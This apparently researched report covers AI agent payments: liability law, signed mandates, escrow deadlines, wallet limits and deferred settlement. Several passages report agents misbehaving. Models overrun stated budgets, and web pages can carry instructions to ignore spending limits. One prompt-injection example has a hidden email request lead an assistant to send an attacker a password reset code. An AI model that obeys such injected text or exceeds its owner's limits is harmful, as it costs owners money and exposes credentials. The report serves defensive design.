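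### When the owner never saw the payment

Banks and courts usually first ask whether the payer authorised the payment. A payer who authorised it normally bears the loss, unless the seller failed to deliver or made some other mistake. If the payer is a consumer and didn't authorise the payment, the bank often has to refund them.

This works reasonably well when a person approves a particular amount for a particular seller. An agent's owner may instead approve a class of payments weeks in advance. Davidovic and Tourpe call this a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. If a fraudulent invoice matches, the owner has authorised the procedure but would not have approved that payment.

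Some mistakes break an explicit instruction. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) considers an agent with a £200 limit that finds a suitable product for £202. A program can block that purchase by comparing the price with the limit. In a harder example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the stated requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs and check bags in again. The owner could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious requirement, even though it was unstated.

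Agency law has long dealt with people who exceed their instructions, but participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable noted that it doesn't directly cover an AI agent, which has no legal personality and can't owe anyone damages. A person or company has to bear the loss, and the agent's owner, its provider and the seller may each have a plausible argument that someone else should.

### What a signed mandate proves

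*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes three kinds of signed records, called mandates, that Google's AP2 keeps. An intent mandate records the owner's goal and spending cap, a cart mandate records the agent's selection, and a payment mandate records the charge.

Suppose A's owner signs an intent mandate for "a report on the European battery market, up to $100". A valid signature shows that someone with the owner's key approved those words and that nobody has altered them since. If A pays $120, the mandate is good evidence that A exceeded its limit. If A pays $100 for a report that is three years old, the purchase still matches the mandate, although the owner may reasonably have expected a current one.

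The signature also can't show whether a thief used the owner's key, whether a web page manipulated A into choosing B, or whether B delivered the report. Someone could also reuse a valid mandate outside the purchase it was meant for. Mohammadkhani and colleagues cite research that found AP2 implementations vulnerable to this attack, known as replay.

In *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, Das (2026) objects that a mandate approves a class of payments, not the particular payment that causes a loss. An agent with permission to pay approved suppliers can still choose the wrong supplier or copy the wrong total. Das proposes that the system moving the money should check the exact amount, recipient and purpose against a single-use approval just before it pays. This would stop someone from changing $50 to $5,000 after approval, but it wouldn't help if the agent had requested approval for the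 wrong amount and the mandate allowed it. Like Hopley's settlement labels, the proposal is only an individual internet draft.

Asking the owner to approve the final purchase would produce better evidence, but Goodwin points out that it would also make the product less attractive. Klungness and colleagues add that neither courts nor regulators have tested AP2's mandates. For now, a seller with a signed mandate can't assume it will win a dispute.

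### The law in the United States

Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers out of their bank accounts. A transfer generally counts as authorised if the consumer gave someone the card or login details used to make it, even if that person went beyond the consumer's instructions. Once the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission, later transfers by that person count as unauthorised.

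Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents and considers the matter largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, says only that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, and Klungness and colleagues consider the question open. The question is in doubt partly because the regulation defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by "a person other than the consumer", and an AI agent is not a legal person.

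That wording probably doesn't help the owner much, whether a court treats the agent like a person to whom the owner gave the login details or as a tool the owner used to make the transfer. The owner has a better case when an outsider seizes control of the agent, as in the AIXBT theft.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unknowingly take on the risk of two agents getting an order wrong. Holding the bank responsible would be a broad reading of the rule if it moved exactly the amount that the owner's agent requested. Agent providers may also have duties. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explain that a company can count as a financial institution under the regulation if it issues a means of accessing an account and agrees to provide transfers.

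Credit cards give consumers more protection. Under Regulation Z, a payment is authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a payment may count as authorised even if the agent exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that were not accepted or not delivered as agreed. The owner in the flight example might try this, although the airline could reply that it supplied the ticket the agent ordered.

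Businesses generally can't use these consumer rules. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, if a bank and its business customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer must usually honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. Many purchases between agents are business purchases, so the owner's main way to recover the loss may be through its contract with the agent's provider. If that contract doesn't cover the mistake, courts have to consider what the owner requested, what the agent did and what records survive.

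### The law in the EU and the UK

In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. Banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or more if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used the payer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the payer consented.

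A less familiar EU rule is more relevant to broad mandates. A payer who approved a payment without knowing the exact amount can request a refund within eight weeks if the amount was higher than they could reasonably have expected. The rule covers payments initiated by or through the seller, such as many card payments, but not transfers that the agent itself sends from the owner's account. EU payment law uses the word "agent" differently, to mean a person or firm that provides services on behalf of a payment company.

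British rules grew out of the same EU directive and remain in force, but the government is reconsidering them. In March, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the Financial Conduct Authority would consider whether agent payments need new regulation. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation launched in July, covers payment services more widely. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, reports that the consultation asks whether the current ideas of authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions still work for AI agents. It closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury has also made a "trust framework" for agent payments a high priority.

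Some participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable thought existing law could handle simple consumer purchases. The company operating the agent would have to hold a licence to initiate payments or work through a licensed firm, and the usual liability rules would apply. They expected more difficulty with corporate payments, where several people may have to approve a transfer and the paying company must decide how much of that authority to give an agent.

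Britain already protects some payers without reversing their payments. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many customers tricked by fraudsters into sending instant bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The transfer remains final, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. The scheme doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, and because it was designed for cases where fraudsters deceive people, it's unclear whether it covers a deceived agent.

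### Holding the money until delivery

Escrow is a compromise between final and reversible payment, and works much like a card authorisation. Coinbase and Shopify built a blockchain version, the Commerce Payments Protocol, in 2025. Once the buyer authorises a payment, a program holds the tokens. It pays the seller when the payment is "captured", or returns the tokens if the operator cancels the purchase or the hold expires.

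While the tokens are in escrow, A can't spend them elsewhere and B can see that the money exists. If A's owner notices a mistake before capture, the operator can cancel the payment without recovering money from B. Citibank found its error the next morning, so a one-day hold could have let it cancel the payment and avoid a lawsuit.

Escrow reduces credit risk, but B has to wait for its money. If B must put $95 into escrow for C, it can't use the $100 that A has put into escrow for B. With the payments for all three contracts in escrow at once, the chain from A to D again ties up $285.

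### Three deadlines

The Agentic Settlement Protocol (ASP) describes how such an escrow could work for purchases like hotel rooms, repairs and freelance work. Mohammadkhani and colleagues, who proposed it, work for XDC AI, which would operate the first version and collect fees from it. Their draft, dated 31 August 2026, contains informal safety arguments and a testing plan, but no measurements from a working escrow.

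A hotel typically holds a room for a limited time, and an escrow holds money for a limited time. If the money goes back to the buyer just as the hotel confirms the room, the hotel may have sold a room without being paid. ASP therefore uses three deadlines:

- The issuance deadline, t_issue, is the last moment at which the seller may confirm the purchase.
- The escrow expiry, t_h, is when the buyer can take back any money the seller hasn't received.
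- The inventory expiry, t_e, is when the seller's own hold on the room or other item ends.

They must satisfy the rule

t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

Here δ allows for differences between clocks, and M is the time needed to complete the payment after the seller confirms. M covers sending the capture transaction, getting it into a block and waiting for finality, plus another δ. The draft suggests 60 seconds for sending, 120 seconds for inclusion in a block and 30 seconds for δ, and gives an expected M of under five minutes.

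Suppose a hotel will hold a room until 3:00:00 p.m. and M is five minutes. The escrow must expire by 2:59:30, so the hotel must confirm before 2:54:30. If it confirms at 2:54:00, the payment should be final by 2:59:00, half a minute before the buyer could take the money back. A seller that can't hold an item for longer than M can't use this form of escrow.

The timing argument holds only if the operator meets its own limits. If its systems fail after the hotel confirms, the buyer may recover the money while keeping the room. Under ASP, the operator must then compensate the hotel, so the hotel depends on the operator's ability to pay.

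### Who confirms delivery

Escrow also needs someone to decide when the seller has delivered. ASP provides four options, and the buyer's agent sees which one applies before it signs:

| Who or what confirms delivery | What happens to the money | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A blockchain program checks the result | The seller is paid with no challenge period | Digital assets on a blockchain |
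| The operator's software signs a receipt based on the seller's records | The seller is paid, but the buyer can challenge for about 24 hours | Shipped goods, appointments and travel |
| The seller signs a statement | The seller is paid, but the buyer can challenge for about 72 hours | On-site services, custom orders and invoices |
| The buyer accepts the work, or an arbiter decides | The money stays in escrow until then | Freelance work |

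For travel and shipped goods, the signed receipt proves only that the operator's software reported a sale, not that the airline issued a ticket or that a parcel left the warehouse. The buyer can compare the receipt with the seller's records, but must do so before the challenge period ends. B's market report would count as freelance work, so B would have to wait for A's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling. A402 can release a result and its payment together, but it can't verify the report's quality either.

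### How a refund promise becomes a loan

After the escrow has paid a seller, the buyer may still be entitled to a refund, for instance under a hotel's cancellation policy. ASP normally allows such refunds for at least 30 days. The operator first takes the refund from the seller's account, then from a reserve withheld from the seller's sales, and then from sales income it has not yet released. If these are not enough, the operator pays from its own pool and tries to recover the money from the seller later.

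That last step exposes the operator to the same credit risk as a card acquirer. Suppose a seller has made $100,000 of sales that buyers can still cancel. The operator holds $10,000 of this in reserve and has yet to pay out another $30,000, and the seller has withdrawn the other $60,000. If the seller fails and every buyer cancels, the operator must cover that $60,000 with its own money. If it keeps the whole 1.5% fee in the draft's example, it would need the fees from $4 million of sales to make up the loss.

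ASP caps the operator's exposure to each seller and counts a possible sale against the cap as soon as it issues a quote. Otherwise, a seller with $90,000 of exposure and a $100,000 cap could receive a hundred $1,000 quotes at the same moment, each of which would fit under the cap on its own. If buyers accepted them all, the exposure would reach $190,000.

The operator must also keep its total liability, L, within a fixed fraction, λ, of its pool:

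L ≤ λ × pool

L includes possible refunds that the sellers' withheld money doesn't cover, payments that might arrive too late, and any other guarantees. If λ is one half, the seller in the example alone requires a pool of at least $120,000.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues argue that this limits the operator's losses even if all sellers default together. Their argument holds only while L stays below the ceiling, and the rule for enforcing the ceiling stops new quotes without reducing existing liabilities. If the operator releases the delayed $30,000 while buyers can still cancel, its exposure to that seller rises from $60,000 to $90,000 even with no new sales. To keep its refund promise within the limit, the operator would have to hold that money back or add to its pool, as well as stop new quotes.

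## Does pre-funding put a hard limit on what an agent can lose?

Pre-funding means setting money aside before promising a payment. Its appeal is that an owner who may never recover a mistaken payment can still limit how much money is at risk. Suppose agent A's wallet holds $50 and A has no other means of paying. A can then lose at most $50, even if someone misleads it, it misreads an invoice, or it pays the same seller forty times, because the ledger rejects any transfer larger than the remaining balance.

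The limit protects A's owner better than it protects sellers. Because x402 verification doesn't reserve money, A could sign five $20 payments against its $50, and five sellers might each find the balance sufficient. Two of the payments would settle and three would fail. Any seller that had delivered before its payment failed would bear the loss.

### A budget the agent can ignore

The owner could instead write "spend no more than $50" in A's instructions. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, call this soft enforcement, because it works only if the agent cooperates. They cite research in which language models often exceeded a stated budget when it was tight. A malicious web page can also contain instructions to ignore the limit. Under hard enforcement, separate software tracks spending and stops the agent at the limit, whether or not it cooperates.

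Ye and Tan had agents attempt each of 70 programming problems twice. In one run, the agents had a budget of 50,000 text tokens (the units of text that AI providers charge for), at most three rounds of revision, and regular messages about how much budget remained. In the other, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits cut average use from 34,606 text tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which could be chance. The budget, the number of rounds and the messages all changed together, so the experiment can't show which saved the most.

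Even hard enforcement can come too late. In another of their experiments, an agent with a limit of 40,000 text tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. AI services report full usage only after finishing an answer, so a monitor can block the next request but not the one that breaks the limit. A wallet avoids this problem when prices are fixed, because the amount is known before any money moves.

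### Rules between the agent and the money

Davidovic and Tourpe build their IMF note around this separation, dividing an agent's payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent interprets what its owner wants, compares sellers and proposes a payment. The control layer checks the proposal against fixed rules, such as the owner's mandate, spending limits and sanctions lists. The settlement layer carries out approved payments without changing or reinterpreting them. If A proposes paying $120 for a report when the limit is $100, the control layer rejects the payment or sends it back for A to revise.

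Davidovic and Tourpe want this boundary because a language model can give different answers to the same request, while a settled payment may be impossible to undo. The model can therefore have flexibility in choosing which report to buy, as long as it can't move money by itself. They present the layers as a design principle and acknowledge that not all existing systems work this way. People still have to write the rules, and a badly chosen rule will approve the wrong payment every time.

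On a blockchain, the wallet itself can enforce limits on an agent's payments. Davidovic and Tourpe point to ERC-6900, a standard for programmable wallets that can cap spending, limit how fast money leaves, restrict who receives it and require approvals. The program checks these conditions before it releases a payment, so no one can get around them just by persuading the agent.

Cloudflare plans similar controls for ordinary customers. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, by Papper, describes an account wallet that a person controls and virtual wallets from which agents spend. The owner can give each virtual wallet an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum transaction size. If an agent needs more, a person can raise the limit or approve a one-time top-up. An allowance of $10 is plenty for services that cost a few cents to try. Papper argues that limits give agents more freedom, since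 an owner worries less about an agent responsible for $10 than one responsible for $1,000.

When Cloudflare announced its agent wallets on 4 August 2026, customers could only reserve a name. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026) notes that the company had not said who would hold the balances. An owner who pre-funds a wallet is exposed to that custodian too. The controls are optional, according to Fortune (2026).

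Each control prevents a different mistake. An approved-seller list would have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop A from buying the same report ten times from B. A $5 maximum per transaction prevents one large error but allows ten $5 errors. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that all three controls compare the current payment with a fixed limit and can't express a relationship between payments. An owner who wants to forbid paying two sellers for the same thing within an hour has to build that rule elsewhere.

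### Automatic top-ups

A wallet that refills itself no longer caps the loss at its opening balance. The most the agent can lose is

B + r × T

where B is the opening balance, r is the refill rate and T is the time until someone stops the refills. With $50 to start, $50 more each hour and a fault that nobody notices for eight hours, A can lose $50 + 8 × $50 = $450. If the owner runs 200 such agents and all of them fail together, the loss reaches $90,000.

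| Refill rule | Time until someone stops it | Most one agent can lose | Most 200 agents can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $50 | $10,000 |
| $10 an hour | 8 hours | $130 | $26,000 |
| $50 an hour | 1 hour | $100 | $20,000 |
| $50 an hour | 8 hours | $450 | $90,000 |
| $50 whenever the wallet is empty, if the agent empties it every minute | 8 hours | $24,050 | $4.81 million |

The arrangement in the last row has no fixed refill rate, so the loss depends on how fast the agent spends. In practice, the owner has given the agent access to the account that refills the wallet, even if the owner thinks of the arrangement as "a $50 wallet".

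Agents that fail independently would rarely all reach their maximum on the same day. But 200 copies of one agent may run the same model with the same instructions, so a single bad update could affect them all. Limiting the shared funding account caps their combined loss. If that account holds only $5,000 for refills, the group can lose no more than $15,000, however long the fault lasts.

An agent's wallet can also receive money from people other than its owner. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away tokens worth about $450,000, had received them from strangers, so the amount its owner had put in didn't limit the loss. An agent that sells services has the same problem when its earnings build up in the wallet it spends from. Its owner can keep the limit at $50 by regularly moving anything above that to a wallet the agent doesn't control.

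Because the loss grows with T, Davidovic and Tourpe recommend "kill switches" that can interrupt an agent before its payments become final. They prefer several switches with graduated responses over a single central switch, which could fail or let an attacker shut everything down. They would also require human approval for large payments, but waiting for approval can delay a payment and leave the recipient short of cash.

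### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost control of an automated trading system for about 45 minutes. The firm had a kind of spending limit, but it was not connected to the system sending the orders.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a software update. A technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where an old trading function remained. That function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell, and lost over $460 million.

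Many of the unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop new orders. Knight relied on staff to watch a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but staff didn't normally review such messages as they came in.

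Knight didn't need $6.65 billion in cash to take these positions. At the time, American share trades settled three business days after they were made, so the firm could take on far larger obligations than it could pay before any money was due. In the top-up formula, r was very large and T was 45 minutes.

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. Since 2011, it has required brokers with direct market access to maintain controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule doesn't apply to a firm that merely gives an agent a wallet, but the same test is useful there. Once A reaches its limit, software has to refuse the next payment without waiting for someone to read an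 alert.

### One budget, several agents

Delegation can multiply a budget. If A may spend $100 and tells five helpers that each of them may spend up to $100, the owner is exposed to $500. Ye and Tan therefore require the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than A's own:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Their software enforced this rule in all 50 trials of a three-agent research team.

*Concordat* (2026), a system for managing agents' work, subtracts each helper's allowance from the parent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. Version 0.0.3 mistakenly accepted negative allowances, so a parent that gave a helper −$50 increased its own budget by $50. The developers fixed this in the next version.

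Agents can overspend a shared budget even when each one follows the rules, if they check the balance at the same time. Suppose five helpers share $10 and all check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $10 and spends $4, for a total of $20. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this kind of timing problem in software that tracked a shared budget without coordinating the helpers, and it overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that coordinated access or divided the budget properly never overspent in 30 runs each. One of these was just a simple counter with a lock that let only one helper update it at a time.

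The failure also happens outside the laboratory. Across 21 software projects, Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets. Eleven entries in the wider catalogue involve delegation. Khan searched for failures, so the catalogue can't show how common they are.

A stablecoin balance is safer than an allowance when several payments are attempted at once. If five helpers each try to send $4 from a wallet holding $10, the blockchain processes the transfers in order, and only two succeed. An allowance that a company tracks in its own database needs separate protection against simultaneous requests. InfoQ reports that Cloudflare hasn't published how its allowances would behave in that situation.

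### Losses outside the wallet

A $50 wallet limits what A can pay, but not necessarily what its owner can owe. If A orders $5,000 of computing on a monthly invoice, the supplier may have a good claim against the owner even though A's wallet could never cover the bill. The agent's running costs can also be billed later. Ye and Tan describe two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025, leaving an engineering team with a $47,000 bill from its AI provider. A small spending wallet wouldn't have prevented this, because the provider billed the team afterwards. To limit such costs too, the owner has to prepay for those services or set a cap that the supplier enforces. Agents that pay by voucher also need a check that the deposit behind the vouchers covers all of them.

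A thief who copies the key to A's wallet can take the $50 and any refills that follow. Small balances work well against this kind of theft. But a thief who obtains the owner's key or gets into the control panel can change the limits. The attacker who stole from AIXBT reportedly went through its control panel, without having to persuade the agent of anything. An agent also shouldn't be able to read the credentials that control its funding account, or find a saved company card when its wallet runs out.

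Some of the worst actions cost almost nothing. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an assistant that may send only one message per task. An attacker's email requests a meeting and also contains a hidden request for a password reset code. The limit works as designed, but the assistant follows the hidden request first and uses its one message to send the attacker the code. The limit then blocks the harmless reply the assistant was supposed to send.

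The same could happen with a one-cent data query if A includes a customer list in the request. To prevent this, the controls must also cover what A sends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes one such rule, which lets an assistant open a single approved web address but not attach any other information to the request. In another of its examples, the assistant may send only one message and does so before reading anything from an outsider, so it has none left by the time an attacker could influence it.

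### What it costs to lock the money

Pre-funding every contract ties up a lot of cash. If all three payments in the chain from A to D go into escrow before work starts, they tie up $285, which is released only as each job is finished.

Suppose D supplies the computing on the first day, C delivers the data on the second and B finishes the report on the third:

| Day | Work under way | Money in escrow | Released at the end of the day |
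|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D's computing | $285 | $90 to D |
| 2 | C's data | $195 | $95 to C |
| 3 | B's report | $100 | $100 to B |

B can't pay C out of A's $100, because A may be entitled to a refund until B delivers, and B couldn't refund money it had already spent. B has to find $95 elsewhere and goes without it for three days.

At 10% annual interest, locking up $95 for three days costs B about eight cents of its $5 profit. The bigger constraint is the number of jobs B can take. With $950 of its own, it can run ten at once and earn $50 every three days, however many customers are waiting. An agent with no savings can't take even one job unless someone lends it the money, which brings back the credit risk that escrow was meant to remove. Longer chains tie up more money. If a chain had ten contracts, starting with a $100 job and ending with a $55 one, and each agent in between kept $5,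 escrow would lock $775.

Net settlement would need only A's $100, assuming everyone delivers. If B never finishes the report, A owes nothing, but B still owes C $95 and C still owes D $90. B's net position changes from +$5 to −$95. Escrow locks an extra $185 so that C and D get paid even then.

The four agents could instead share one escrow of $100 that pays $90 to D, $5 to C and $5 to B. This saves the $185, but either D or A then bears more risk, depending on when D is paid. If D must wait until A has the finished report, its payment depends on the work of two agents it didn't choose. If D is paid as soon as the computing is done, A loses the $90 whenever C or B later fails.

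Variable prices add to the cost of pre-funding, because a hard limit requires reserving enough for the most expensive likely outcome. Khan's software estimates the cost of each AI request beforehand and refuses any that might exceed the budget. By default, it reserves four to six times the actual cost. Khan calculates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to set aside $3,000 to buy $500 of service. More accurate estimates cut the reserve to roughly the actual cost, but add about one to two seconds to each request. For models that generate hidden reasoning, the software can't guarantee the limit, because the provider may charge for reasoning text, which settings on the final answer don't restrict.

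### How banks pre-fund instant payments

Instant payments between American banks involve the same choice between locked cash and credit. Corporate One's *Immediate Payments FAQ* describes RTP, the private service, as a "prefunded, real-time, gross settlement model". Participating banks put money in a joint account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or appoint another institution to fund their payments. RTP moves balances between them on its own ledger. A bank receiving a payment on a Sunday night doesn't have to trust the sending bank to pay on Monday, because the money is already in the joint account.

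The sending bank must keep enough money in the joint account to cover payments it can't fully predict. If the account runs short, its customers' payments fail even if the bank has plenty of money elsewhere. The Federal Reserve therefore allows banks to move funds into the joint account outside normal business hours through its instant-payment service, FedNow. Banks that pay through FedNow itself can also borrow from the Federal Reserve during the day, on the same terms as for its other services, which reduces the cash they need in advance.

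A company that gives each of its 200 agents $50 ties up $10,000, even if only a few of them buy anything on a given day. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that companies should keep their money in one place and give agents limited permission to spend it. If no more than 40 agents ever need their full $50 at the same time, a shared balance of $2,000 is enough. However, each agent's $50 limit then depends on the permission software working correctly, because the shared balance is larger than $50.

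### Letting a model manage the cash

Someone has to decide how much money to make available to an agent. If it has too little, useful payments fail, and if it has too much, a mistake costs more. Bank cash managers make a similar decision each morning about how much to set aside for the day's payments. They can save money by waiting for incoming payments and using those to pay others, but if the incoming money arrives late or not at all, it may delay an urgent payment.

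In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose AI model could make such decisions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model, which had no special training for the task, three short written scenarios and repeated each one ten times.

In the simplest scenario, a bank had $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arise in the next period. The model held back both small payments every time. It gave the same answer when the researchers reworded the question or raised the amounts into the billions. It also held them back in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%.

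Aldasoro and Desai see this as stable, prudent behaviour, but stability alone is weak evidence of good judgement. A cash manager who acts the same way whether the chance of the urgent payment is 50% or 0.5% may not be weighing the odds at all. The scenario also left out the cost of delaying the small payments, so it has no single correct answer.

The next scenario was more demanding. The bank had $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It had a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the next. The consequences of each choice can be worked out:

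| Sent now | Cash left if the $2 arrives | Cash left if it doesn't | Chance of being unable to make the urgent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12 | $10 | 0% |
| $1 | $11 | $9 | 5% |
| $2 | $10 | $8 | 5% |
| Both | $9 | $7 | 50% |

In nine of ten runs, the model sent only the $1 payment. Sending the $2 payment instead would have settled twice as much at the same 5% risk, and sending nothing would have avoided the risk. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the choice wasn't fully optimal. The choice also seems inconsistent with the simpler scenario, where the model avoided even a 0.5% chance of falling short.

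In the last scenario, the model had to decide how much cash to set aside at a cost of 1.5%. The bank had to pay $5 in the first period and had a 90% chance of having to pay an urgent $10 in the second. It also had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period. The model chose $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the others. Choosing $5 was sensible, because another $5 would have cost 7.5 cents to cover an unlikely shortfall, but the arithmetic behind the choice was less sound. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model considered the chance that both receipts would fail and put the risk of borrowing at 0.045%. But one missed receipt is enough to leave the bank short. If the receipts are independent, the risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, which is 40 times the model's figure.

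The researchers also had ChatGPT's agent mode, running on the newer GPT-5, fill in an online form with similar questions. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client that normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form by itself and tended to refer the suspicious cases to a person. The paper does not score these answers or compare them with those of human cash managers.

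No real money moved in any of the tests, and newer models may do better at the arithmetic. A company could use such a model to request top-ups for its agents and cap the daily total with a fixed rule outside the model, so that the model doesn't set its own limit.

The experiments also had only one decision-maker. In a real payment system, one bank's outgoing payment is another bank's incoming cash. If every bank used the same cautious model and held back small payments in case of an urgent one, the incoming payments they were all counting on would arrive late. Aldasoro and Desai leave this for future work, and Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents built on similar models could all need cash at the same time.

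## How does credit return when agents settle later?

Settling each purchase separately leaves little room for credit risk, but it works badly for purchases of a cent or less. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) first explains that a blockchain charges a fee for each transaction, so an agent that pays at every step pays more in fees the more steps it takes. Wang and colleagues measured a fee of roughly 0.17 cents per transaction, which is about a sixth of the price of a one-cent request and more than the full price of a 0.1-cent request.

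An agent that makes 1,000 requests in a row and waits one second for each payment loses nearly 17 minutes. Its owner could avoid the wait by prepaying every seller, but that locks up money with sellers the agent may hardly use.

Developers have therefore added deferred settlement. The seller is then making a loan unless the buyer has put money aside to cover the payments it promises. If the deferral is funded in this way, the seller's main task is to collect on time.

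### Deposits and running totals in x402

x402's batch settlement, announced on 11 May, is funded. x402's *Batch Settlement* gives example settings for a seller of weather data that charges at most one cent a request. Suppose A buys from B on those terms:

1. **Deposit.** A puts USDC into an escrow program on the blockchain. The standard deposit is five times the maximum price, so five cents here.
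2. **Voucher.** With each request, A signs a voucher for the running total. The first lets B take up to one cent of the deposit, the second up to two cents, and the third up to three.
3. **Delivery.** B checks the signature and sends the data without waiting for the blockchain.
4. **Claim.** Every 60 seconds, B's software submits the latest vouchers from up to 100 buyers in one transaction. The ledger then records how much of each deposit belongs to B.
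5. **Settlement.** Every five minutes, another transaction moves the claimed money to B's wallet.
6. **Refund.** Once an hour, B's software returns whatever is left in idle deposits.

B needs to keep only the newest voucher, because it includes everything A owed before.

A can also withdraw its deposit without B's help, but under these settings it must wait 24 hours. Suppose A takes three cents' worth of data and asks for its five cents back straight away. B's software will try to claim 1,440 times before the withdrawal can go through, and one success secures the three cents. As long as B refuses vouchers that exceed the deposit, A can avoid paying only if B fails to claim throughout those 24 hours.

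That could still happen. B might lose its vouchers in a restart if it keeps them only in memory, or its claiming software might stay broken over a weekend. The contract also allows delays as short as 15 minutes. Cantina's *Coinbase*, a security review of the contract, gives an example with that delay. A buyer deposits $100, signs a voucher for $80, receives the service and immediately starts a withdrawal. If the seller can't reach the blockchain for 15 minutes, the buyer takes back the full $100 and the voucher becomes worthless. Cantina recommends delays of hours or days when more money is at stake.

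Claiming on time doesn't help a seller whose wallet Circle has frozen. The contract can pay only the address named when the buyer opened the deposit, so the seller's money stays stuck in the contract. Coinbase has acknowledged this problem.

Buyers also face a risk, because vouchers never expire. Suppose A signs a voucher for $200 against a $100 deposit. B claims $50, and A withdraws the other $50. If A later adds $100 to the same deposit for a different purpose, B can use the old voucher to take all of it. Cantina advises buyers to sign for the smallest amount necessary.

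The standard five-cent deposit is also too small for a busy agent. At 20 requests a second, A would use it up in a quarter of a second and need another blockchain transaction to top it up, which would bring back most of the fees that batching was meant to save. A $12 deposit would last a minute, and A would have to lock up $17,280 to go a full day without a top-up.

### Sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol

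Sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and Tempo, work in much the same way. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares them to a petrol pump that reserves money on a card before the driver fills up and charges the exact amount afterwards. A session can need as few as two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to close it, whether the buyer signs ten vouchers or 10,000.

MPP's *Sessions* gives the example of an AI model that costs $0.000025 per text token. A buyer deposits $10, enough for 400,000 text tokens, and signs a new voucher for each chunk of the answer. If either side stops, the other loses about one chunk, or 2.5 cents at 1,000 text tokens a chunk, so neither has to trust the other with the price of the whole answer.

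The seller has less time to react than in the x402 example. A buyer can submit a request on the blockchain to close the session, and 15 minutes later it can withdraw whatever part of its deposit the seller hasn't collected, including money it has already spent. If the buyer has stopped sending requests to the seller, the seller gets no other sign that it is leaving. MPP therefore tells sellers to check for closing requests every minute, which gives them about 15 chances to respond. Sellers with few open sessions may check every five minutes, which gives them about three.

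A longer delay protects the seller but keeps the buyer's money locked up for longer if the seller disappears. The buyer waits a day with x402's example settings, compared with 15 minutes with MPP. Sessions also have no expiry date, so a buyer that forgets to close one leaves its deposit locked up. An agent that opens sessions with five helpers, at $10 each, locks up $50 even if it uses only one of them.

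### Cloudflare's scheme without a deposit

Cloudflare had earlier proposed a way to defer x402 payments without a deposit. In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues wanted to allow time to settle disputes and to combine charges into one payment, which would make accounting easier. They drew on Cloudflare's pay per crawl, a trial service that lets websites charge crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for AI companies and others.

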